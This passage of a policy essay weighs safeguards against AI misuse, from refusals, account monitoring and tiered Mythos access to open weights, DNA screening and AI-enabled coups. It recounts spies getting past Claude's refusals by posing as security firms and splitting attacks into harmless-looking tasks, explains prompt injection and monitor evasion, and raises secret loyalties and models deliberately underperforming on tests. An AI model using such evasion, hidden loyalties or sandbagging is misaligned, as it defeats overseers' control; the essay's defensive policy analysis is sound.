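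A person who recruits hackers has to pay them and trust them not to talk. An AI agent removes both problems, though it may refuse. In 2025, spies got around Claude's refusals by claiming to work for security companies and by splitting the attack into tasks that each looked legitimate.

### How much stronger the newest models are at hacking

In April 2026 Anthropic judged its Claude Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release because of its skill at hacking. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence and distinguished between two skills an attacker needs, finding a software flaw and building an exploit for it.

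Mythos Preview's jump in exploit capability was real. Epoch AI combined about 15 benchmarks into an index and estimated that the model was seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, by Britain's AI Security Institute, also reports a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. Mythos Preview completed the institute's "Cooling Tower" simulation in three of ten attempts, and no other model had completed it.

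The gain in finding flaws is less certain. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave selected companies access to Mythos Preview so that they could secure their software. Reports of serious flaws at 21 notable organisations then rose to 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. But the project included up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws for that money. When the maintainers of curl, which is heavily checked software, tried Mythos Preview, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

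People still mattered in the early deployments. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reports that success may depend less on fully autonomous hacking than on how well people direct these systems and check their results. This favours well-organised spies as much as well-organised defenders.

### When a stranger takes over someone else's agent

Agents also allow attackers to misuse a system whose owner is innocent. An attacker can hide instructions in an email or web page that the agent will read, a technique called prompt injection. If the agent follows them, it acts from its owner's account and with the owner's permissions. Anthropic's 2026 report lists prompt injection of OpenClaw assistants among the methods opportunistic criminals use.

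A tool can be tricked in the same way, but the result is a bad answer that a person may catch, whereas a hijacked agent can send the money itself. Narrow permissions limit what the attacker gains, but checking customers' identities doesn't help, because the customer is who they claim to be.

### Refusals, filters and identity checks

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and add filters that check questions and answers separately. Both have to work at the moment of the request if the system is a tool, because a single answer may be all the user needs. With an agent, a company has many more chances to notice. Suppose a monitor has only a 1% chance of recognising any one request as part of an attack:

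```
chance of noticing = 1 − (1 − 0.01)^n

n = 1    →   1%
n = 100  →  63%
n = 500  →  99%
```

The formula assumes that each request gives an independent chance of detection, so it overestimates the chance of catching an attacker who disguises every request in the same way. Still, the sustained activity of the 2025 espionage campaign eventually exposed it. Companies that expect agents should therefore monitor what an account does over days, as well as judge individual requests. This reduces privacy, since the provider has to keep and examine records of ordinary customers' work.

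Refusals also often fail to stop misuse. Zhang and colleagues found their large gains for novices despite the models' existing safeguards. Stricter refusals would block more students and security researchers, who ask many of the same questions as people who intend harm.

Identity checks make it harder for a banned user to return under a new name, and they give investigators a starting point. They work for both tools and agents, but only while the account's owner is the one using it. In one of Anthropic's cases, criminals stole a company's access key and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

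### One model under two regimes

A company can also give different customers different levels of access to the same model. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers, in collaboration with the US government. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* describes the two as "one model with a safety switch". When someone asks Fable a risky question about hacking, biology or chemistry, the software can pass the question to a weaker model and tell the user. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Anthropic lifted some of these safeguards for Mythos.

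Anthropic says the hand-off happens in under 5% of sessions and, because the company set it cautiously, affects some harmless requests. Most people therefore get nearly all of the model's benefits, while defenders use its most dangerous skills before attackers do. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* calls the earlier Project Glasswing "differential access" and urges policymakers to treat AI hacking as a national security risk.

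Early results are encouraging but limited. Anthropic found no malicious hacking with Fable or Mythos in the period its 2026 report covers, although Fable was available for less than three months of that period. All the hacking cases involved Anthropic's weaker models, which were good enough for large thefts, so restricting the strongest model will not stop attacks like these.

The head start is also short. Epoch AI estimated in October that the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind the leading closed ones in hacking. On that estimate, holding back Mythos Preview in April gave defenders roughly half a year. A company with a security team can fix a good deal of software in that time, but it is not much use to a hospital that is slow to update its systems.

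Forrester adds that Mythos requires approval and a large budget, so it widens the divide between organisations that can afford good defences and those that can't. A government could narrow this divide by paying for hospitals and local water companies to have access, or by having a public agency run the model on their software.

### Open weights

Nearly every safeguard described so far depends on the model running on a company's computers. Anyone can download an open-weight model, remove its refusals and run it without monitoring, and the developer can't take it back. Anthropic detected the 2025 spies because they were its customers. If they had used an open-weight model on their own machines, there would have been no account to ban and probably no report.

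Supporters of open weights reply, with good reason, that these models stop a few companies from deciding who may use AI and for what. A hospital can run one without sharing patients' records, outside researchers can examine the models properly, and a government can't cut off its critics by pressuring a single supplier. Open models may also help defenders. Epoch AI cites a claim by the security start-up AISLE that even some small open models can recognise several of the security flaws that Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos Preview.

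The two sides often use different measures of risk. Supporters of release usually focus on *marginal* risk, which is how much a release adds to what people can already do. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial of this kind, which compared how much the company's new Beam model and Kimi K3, an existing Chinese model, helped novices plan a biological attack. Experts scored the plans on 14 points. The trial was too small to produce statistically significant results and involved no laboratory work, so it could inform the decision to release Beam but couldn't settle it.

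Marginal risk is a sensible measure for one release, but it can mislead over a series of them. If each of ten releases is 10% more helpful to a criminal than the last, no single release looks important, yet the tenth is 2.6 times as helpful as the model before the first. A regulator should therefore also compare each model with a fixed baseline, such as what a person could do with the internet alone.

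As with limits on computing power, the case for open weights depends on whether the danger comes from tools or agents. Open weights are hardest to justify for tools with dangerous scientific knowledge, because one copy of a model is enough to produce a dangerous answer. They are somewhat easier to justify for agents that are dangerous because of their numbers, since anyone who wants to run thousands of them has to buy or rent a lot of chips, and cloud companies can check who is renting.

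Restrictions make the most sense when outside testers find that a model gives substantial new help with mass-casualty weapons. The restrictions should last only long enough for defences to catch up, because comparable models will probably become available anyway. The case for openness is stronger for other models.

### Checks that don't depend on the model

Screening DNA orders works even when every safeguard on the model has failed, because it applies to a physical product. The supplier can look for dangerous sequences and check whether the customer has a good reason to want them.

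However, screening needs regular improvement. One of the three tasks in *ABC-Bench* was evading this kind of screening, and the agents beat the median expert at that too. Screening companies should use the same agents to look for weaknesses in their own checks. The law should also require screening, because otherwise a customer refused by one supplier can go to another.

Public defences, the core of Narayanan and Kapoor's resilience agenda, matter whether AI systems are tools or agents, but they have to work faster against agents. Epoch AI expects that if skills like those of Mythos became widely available, companies would need to fix security flaws much sooner to avoid a large rise in successful attacks. Anthropic's 2026 report describes a Russian espionage group whose AI agents rebuilt its malicious software whenever security products detected it. Defences that rely on recognising earlier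 attacks will do badly against such a group, so governments should put more money into secure software and backups that let victims recover.

### When the dangerous user is in charge

Filters and access lists work only if the people who run the AI are trustworthy. The head of an AI company or a government would pass every identity check, have top-level access, and could order engineers to turn off the AI's refusals. This may be the largest risk, since Bengio now thinks people using AI to concentrate power are more likely to cause a catastrophe than accidental loss of control is.

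*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, analyses the extreme case, in which a small group uses AI to seize power illegally. Davidson discusses the paper in AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025). Would-be dictators have always needed help from many other people, such as soldiers, who may decline to fire on a crowd, and officials, who may leak the plan. AI that replaces these people removes that check on power.

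The paper identifies three ways in which AI could make a coup easier. Leaders could replace staff with AI systems loyal to them personally instead of to the law. Someone could build a *secret loyalty* into a system, so that it appears to serve everyone but obeys one person at critical moments. And a few people could have exclusive access to unmatched abilities in areas such as planning, hacking and weapons design.

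The difference between tools and agents depends on which helpers the plotters can do without:

| Step | Usual helpers | With tools | With agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Advisers and strategists | AI can replace many of them | AI can also adjust the plan as events unfold |
| Watching opponents | Informers and analysts | AI can replace most of the analysts | AI can also break into phones and computers |
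| Taking control by force | Soldiers and police | People still carry out the orders | Armed drones and robots could do part of it |
| Running the country afterwards | Officials and engineers | Fewer people, but still many | AI could do much of the work |

The chance that a plot stays secret depends heavily on how many people it needs. As a simple model, suppose each person who has to cooperate has an independent 1% chance of exposing it. With 500 people, the chance that nobody does is 0.99^500, or 0.7%. If tools replace 100 analysts and advisers, the chance rises to only 1.8%, because the plotters still need the other 400 people. If agents reduce the group to 20, it rises to 82%.

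In reality people don't decide independently. Soldiers watch each other, and many will join whichever side seems to be winning. This could make human resistance weaker than in the model, or much stronger if one refusal encourages others. A large human army also remains a barrier to anyone who controls only a few machines. But Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar point out that past coups have sometimes succeeded with just a few battalions, when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. A country could therefore be at risk long before it automates its whole army.

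Agents could be a better check on abuses of power than people if they reliably refused illegal orders, since every copy would refuse. But someone could remove that protection by retraining them. A government should require several independent officials to approve any change to what a military or police system will refuse. It should let outside testers look for secret loyalties, using the methods developers use to find hidden goals. It should also buy these systems from more than one company, so that a single hidden loyalty can't compromise them all. People plotting to seize power have a selfish reason for caution too, because a group that hands its army to agents may be unable to control them.

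### What a ruler can do with tools alone

Tools make some kinds of repression much cheaper even if people still make every arrest. Suppose a government wants to read all the messages of 10 million citizens, who each send 50 a day. A person who reads one message every five seconds for eight hours gets through 5,760, so the job needs about 87,000 readers. A model the size of the one in the earlier calculation of inference limits, with messages averaging 100 tokens, needs far less:

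```
tokens a day   = 10 million × 50 × 100     = 5 × 10¹⁰
computation    = 5 × 10¹⁰ × 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP  = 10²² FLOP a day
one H100       ≈ 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP a day at full efficiency
chips needed   = about 116, or 580 at 20% efficiency
```

A surveillance system that only reads and reports is a tool by Karnofsky's definition, but it would replace a workforce the size of a small city. It would need fewer chips than Aguirre's reporting threshold, which is about 1,000 of the same type, so controls on computing power would not cover it. Anthropic's 2026 report includes real attempts to build surveillance systems that identify and monitor dissidents.

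The owner of a chatbot that millions of people consult could also sway users by tilting its answers towards one political party. Judging by the trial in which analysts mostly took the side that their agent argued for, many users wouldn't notice. Regular public tests that compare chatbots' answers to political questions would make the tilt harder to hide.

Surveillance and persuasion can also weaken the human check on a coup indirectly. For example, a ruler who can identify the officers most likely to refuse to take part can dismiss them in advance. Tools therefore weaken the check more than the simple model implies, but agents weaken it even more because they make the remaining officers unnecessary.

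Courts and legislatures have to limit this misuse, through rules on what data the police may collect and independent access to the logs of what the police asked the model. Better filters won't prevent it, because the state is the customer or owns the model.

### Restricting access and spreading power

Policies against ordinary criminals and policies against dictators can work against each other. Restricting access to a powerful model reduces the number of people who might misuse it, but gives a greater advantage to those who still have access.

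Suppose 10,000 organisations have a dangerous model, and each has a one-in-a-million chance per year of causing a catastrophe with it. The total risk is about 1% a year. Restricting the model to ten organisations reduces that risk to 0.001%. But if those ten have no serious rivals, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of using its advantage to seize power, the total risk is back to about 1%. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, but the example shows that restricting access can replace the risk of misuse with an equally large risk that someone seizes power.

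The most important factor is whether people can defend themselves against a misuse of AI by having access to it too. Having the same pathogen design does very little to help the victims of a group that used AI to create it. But when one party uses AI to plan a campaign, find flaws in software or argue in court, its rivals are much safer with a similar system of their own. This difference favours restricting particular abilities while spreading the rest as widely as possible, and Fable and Mythos are an early attempt at that.

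The weakness of that arrangement is that one company, with some involvement from one government, decides who gets the unrestricted version. Published criteria and a right of appeal would make favouritism harder. Access for defenders in other countries and for the company's competitors, and an outside body that can see how the company itself uses the model, would also help. Without these, tiered access could become the exclusive access that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar warn about.

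The case for restricting access is stronger for agents that might escape control than for dependable tools, because having fewer operators also reduces the chance of an accident. But obedient agents are the most useful systems for someone planning a coup, so learning to control agents would make it more important to spread power.

### A verdict on each measure

A government that expects tools should put DNA screening and limits on surveillance first. If it expects agents instead, it should give higher priority to account monitoring, faster software repairs and safeguards on military systems. In both cases it needs rules for the people in charge, since the other measures barely constrain them.

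| Measure | With tools | With agents | Against those in charge | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals and filters | Have to catch the first dangerous answer | Get many chances if someone monitors the account | Weak, since owners can remove them | Robust, but leaky |
| Identity checks | Deter some criminals | Also useful when people rent chips, but don't stop hijacking | None | Robust for the riskiest uses, with a cost to privacy |
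| Access by tier | Keeps some dangerous answers from most people | Gives defenders a head start | Harmful if insiders control the list | Worth having if narrow and open to outside review |
| Limits on open weights | Strongest case, since one copy may be enough | Useful, though large numbers of agents also need chips | Harmful, because they remove independent copies | Restrict only the most dangerous models, and only for a time |
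| DNA screening | Stops some plans before they become physical | Equally useful, but agents will test it harder | Some value if suppliers are independent | Robust, and should be compulsory |
| Public defences | Limit the damage | Have to work much faster | Help against hacking, but not against arrest | Robust |
| Shared control and outside audits | Limit surveillance and private advantage | Also protect the human check on force | The main safeguard | Robust, and most urgent before armies and police adopt agents |

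## Setting priorities without knowing which case will hold

A government has a limited number of inspectors and limited time to pass laws, and it has to use both before anyone knows whether the first transformative AI will be a tool or an agent. It can still compare measures by their expected value, the average of the possible results weighted by how likely each one is.

### Comparing two measures

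Let p be the probability that the first transformative systems are tools. If a measure is worth T in that case and A if agents come first, then:

```
expected value = p × T + (1 − p) × A
```

Suppose a regulator can use the same 50 inspectors either to enforce human approval of every action or to run real-time monitoring. The scores below are illustrative, and measure the improvement over doing nothing:

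| | With tools (T) | With agents (A) |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of every action | 6 | −1 |
| Monitoring | 2 | 7 |

```
approval   = 6p − (1 − p)   = 7p − 1
monitoring = 2p + 7(1 − p)  = 7 − 5p

approval is better if 7p − 1 > 7 − 5p, so if p > 2/3
```

The regulator only needs to judge whether p is above two thirds. Someone who puts p at 30% and someone who puts it at 60% should both choose monitoring, even though they disagree a good deal about the future.

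The scores can matter more than p. Giving approval a 6 is generous, because people have to decide whether to act on a tool's advice anyway. If approval scores only 3 with tools, it wins only when p is above 89%, and at 2 or less it never wins.

Officials who won't estimate p can compare the possible mistakes instead. If the regulator chooses approval and agents come first, it scores −1 instead of a possible 7, a loss of 8 points. Choosing monitoring loses 4 points if tools come first. Monitoring is therefore the safer choice on these scores.

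### Mixed worlds, disasters and policies that change the odds

The formula allows for two cases, but tools and agents already coexist. A measure's value in a mixed world may not be the midpoint of its values in the other two. If agents send reviewers thousands of requests a day, the reviewers have less time to study a tool's advice on a major decision. Approval might then be worth 0 rather than the midpoint, 2.5. A planner can account for this by giving the mixed world its own probability and score.

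Averages can also obscure a small chance of catastrophe. Suppose approval's −1 covers only ordinary delays, and careless approvals add a 1-in-100 chance of a catastrophe that scores −1,000. That lowers the −1 by another 10 points, and approval now requires p to be above 82%. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, the score falls by only a tenth of a point, and nobody can tell which probability is right. It therefore seems wiser to set minimum protections against catastrophe first, such as outside testing of every leading model, and then use expected value to divide up the remaining money and staff.

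The third problem is that policies can change p. The scores compare a measure with doing nothing in the same case, so they don't show which case is better to live in. Suppose a government thinks a world of tools is 20 points better than a world of agents, and expects a strict approval rule to raise p from 0.5 to 0.6 by slowing agents. That shift is worth 2 points and the rule itself is worth 3.2 at p = 0.6, for a total of 5.2, more than the 4.5 that monitoring offers at p = 0.5. Aguirre's case for limiting autonomy follows this reasoning. Someone more afraid of a dictator with an obedient tool would rate the world of tools 20 points worse instead, and reject the rule.

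### Measures that arrive too late

If tools come first and agents soon follow, a measure designed for tools helps only during whatever is left of the tool phase when it starts:

```
share of the tool phase covered = (length − delay) / length
```

A measure that takes 18 months to start covers only the last quarter of a 24-month tool phase, which cuts a score of 6 to 1.5. If the phase lasts 12 months, the measure misses it, and a reversing measure, which helps during the tool phase but does harm afterward, would do only harm.

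These figures are realistic. OpenAI planned to launch its Operator agent only a little over two years after releasing ChatGPT. The EU's AI Act took over three years to pass and will be difficult to amend, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *The closing window for AI governance*. If legislators had begun a law covering only chatbots when ChatGPT was released, and it had taken as long, it would have passed after Operator's planned launch. The early stages of legislation can go faster. The FRONTIER Act, an American bill on the oversight of leading models, went from discussion draft to introduced bill in seven weeks, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. But Congress still hasn't passed it.

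The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that a requirement to test models before release is effective only if the responsible agency has the staff and tools to keep up with every release. Governments should therefore start early on slow work that is useful whether the first transformative systems are tools or agents, such as hiring testers and negotiating ways to verify a treaty. They can postpone rules that suit only one case, provided they can introduce them quickly.

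### Waiting for evidence

In the earlier example, with p at 0.5, the better fixed choice is monitoring, worth 4.5. A government that could find out which case holds before choosing would get 6 half the time and 7 the other half, or 6.5 on average. The ability to wait or switch is therefore worth up to 2 points, minus any harm done in the meantime.

Giving a law an expiry date is one way to keep that ability. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the draft Great American AI Act would override state laws on AI model development for three years. Three years is too long for a measure that could turn from helpful to harmful, since that is longer than the time between the releases of ChatGPT and Operator. One year with an option to renew would be safer.

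Another way is to write a rule now and have a regulator activate it when the evidence crosses a published threshold. Crossing the threshold has to bring the duty into force rather than start the drafting. At the doubling rate METR reported in November, the length of task AI can complete would double five times in 18 months. If a government began drafting when agents could do a week's work and took 18 months to bring the rule into force, agents could by then do about 32 weeks' work.

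Several things that regulators can observe would make reasonable triggers:

- More agents get permission to act. Britain's AI Security Institute graded over 1,000 public servers that connect AI models to outside software by how much autonomy they allow. Between December 2024 and July 2025, it increasingly saw new finance servers that let a model transfer assets or trade, where others only let it read data. A further rise could activate payment limits and compulsory insurance.
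- AI speeds up AI research. The Centre for Future Generations uses a threefold speed-up of the whole research process as a marker in its scenarios. The same marker could activate limits on computing power for large groups of research agents.
- Agents become reliable at ordinary work. The Centre's marker is that they can plan and complete well-defined tasks of more than five steps, of the kind common in low-to-average-paying jobs. Companies' own records would be better evidence of this than benchmarks.
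- Human reviewers stop noticing danger. If they catch fewer than half of the dangerous requests that testers plant, say, the company would have to replace routine approvals with automatic limits.

Waiting for harm to become imminent is a worse trigger for government action. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) reports that a draft bill from Anthropic would let the American government act against advanced models only in cases of imminent, catastrophic risk. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the bill could make it legally harder than it is today to stop the release of a dangerous model. An imminence test also leaves too little time to act in either case, because a tool can give a dangerous answer in seconds and an agent may finish an attack before officials agree that one is coming.

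Companies might try to avoid a trigger, for instance by making a model do badly on a test where a good result would bring new duties. Regulators should therefore use several measures and collect some of the data themselves. They also shouldn't wait for certainty, since in the earlier example monitoring becomes the better choice once the chance that the first systems will be agents passes one third.

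### What scenario studies add

Officials already use scenarios to test plans against futures they can't predict. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) gives British departments five of them. It includes autonomy under "adoption", which covers how widely people use AI and how much they let it do alone. It scores capability and adoption from 1 to 5:

| Scenario | Capability | Adoption | What people still do |
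|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 1 | Often limit AI's access and autonomy |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 3 | Often grant significant autonomy and check in periodically |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 4 | Stay in the loop for most tasks, directing teams of agents |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 5 | Approve high-level strategy while agents run whole projects |
| Take-Off | 5 | 4 | Sign off on recommendations they struggle to understand |

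The Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy scenarios have the same capability score, but people stay in the loop in only one of them. The Government Office for Science attributes the difference to social, legal and practical limits, including a shortage of computing power. Governments can influence some of those limits even if they can't influence how capable the models are.

The Slow Burn scenario comes closest to the tool case, but its office workers still manage several agents, and AI adds too little to the economy to count as transformative. The scenario also already looks dated, because its AI in 2030 can complete software tasks that would take a person days, and METR's measurements suggest models could already do that in 2026.

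The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* also has five scenarios, which vary in how concentrated AI development is and in whether progress leads quickly to fully autonomous general agents or levels off into narrower systems. In one of the two endings of Plateau, the scenario where progress levels off, people in 2029 see AI as just another tool.

The other ending, which *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) describes in more detail, shows how quickly a tool phase could end. In mid-2027 a company builds an agent that works reliably for long periods, and policymakers dismiss it as an isolated success. Four months later a rival releases a similar open-weight model without the scaffolding that makes it a reliable agent. Outsiders write their own scaffolding, and by December they have removed the safeguards too. A wave of automated hacking follows, and governments hurriedly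 ban the publication of large models, but the copies already released can't be recalled. The scenario is useful for testing policies, though it isn't evidence that these events will happen. A measure that took 18 months to start would have come too late to affect any of them.

Both studies link autonomy closely to capability, so their most tool-like futures are those in which AI falls short of expectations. Neither includes a future in which tools transform science while people make the decisions. The Foresight Institute's Tool AI pathway does, and the institute's *Two new AI futures mapped out* adds that the forecasting site Metaculus has published questions tied to the pathway's milestones. Such forecasts could help officials estimate p. Other studies leave autonomy out of their main framework. The OECD (2024), for instance, built four scenarios around safety and access.

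The British report advises departments to check whether a plan still works in each scenario and to look for actions that help in several. It doesn't recommend particular policies. The health department first assumed that AI would be highly capable, so it applied this method to only three of the five scenarios. That assumption is reasonable for a health service preparing for upheaval, but it excluded Slow Burn, the scenario closest to the tool case.

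Based on its scenarios, the Centre for Future Generations recommends more technical experts throughout government, rules that officials can revise quickly, quantitative forecasts, and defences that improve as attacks do. This is good advice for both tools and agents, but it is so general that it would probably be good advice in any future.

The scenarios can't be used to estimate p, because neither study estimates how likely its futures are and both had to choose which ones to include. The Centre for Future Generations started with nine yes-or-no conditions, which allow 512 combinations, and kept those it thought most relevant to policy. It left out futures with powerful open-weight models but no large-scale misuse, even though it considered them plausible. The earlier British study, the Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report*, deliberately avoided largely favourable futures.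 Setting p at 20% because one scenario in five is tool-like would therefore reflect how the scenarios were chosen.

Scenarios can't show that a policy would work either, because the writer decides what happens next. Avin writes in *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* that no method of exploring the future of AI reliably predicts it, but that these methods can still reduce surprises.

### Whether planning for both spreads effort too thin

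A regulator that prepares for both cases may not be ready for either. Suppose it has 60 staff and needs at least 40 to test agents as fast as companies release them. If it assigns 30 to agents and 30 to tools, it will fall behind on agents and may not do much better on tools. It might do more good by concentrating on the more likely case.

This objection is serious because many measures only work above a certain size, but much of the work is the same in both cases. A core team of 40 could test models, investigate incidents and set standards for logs whether the models are tools or agents. The regulator could assign 15 of the other 20 staff to the more likely case and five to drafting and testing rules for the other. If the other case came to look more likely, the 15 could switch to it and use the rules already drafted.

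Some decisions don't allow this. A legislature either exempts passive systems from strict liability or it doesn't, and companies will build their products around the answer. The legislature has to decide based on its best estimate of p, how bad each mistake would be, and how hard the exemption would be to repeal once companies depended on it.
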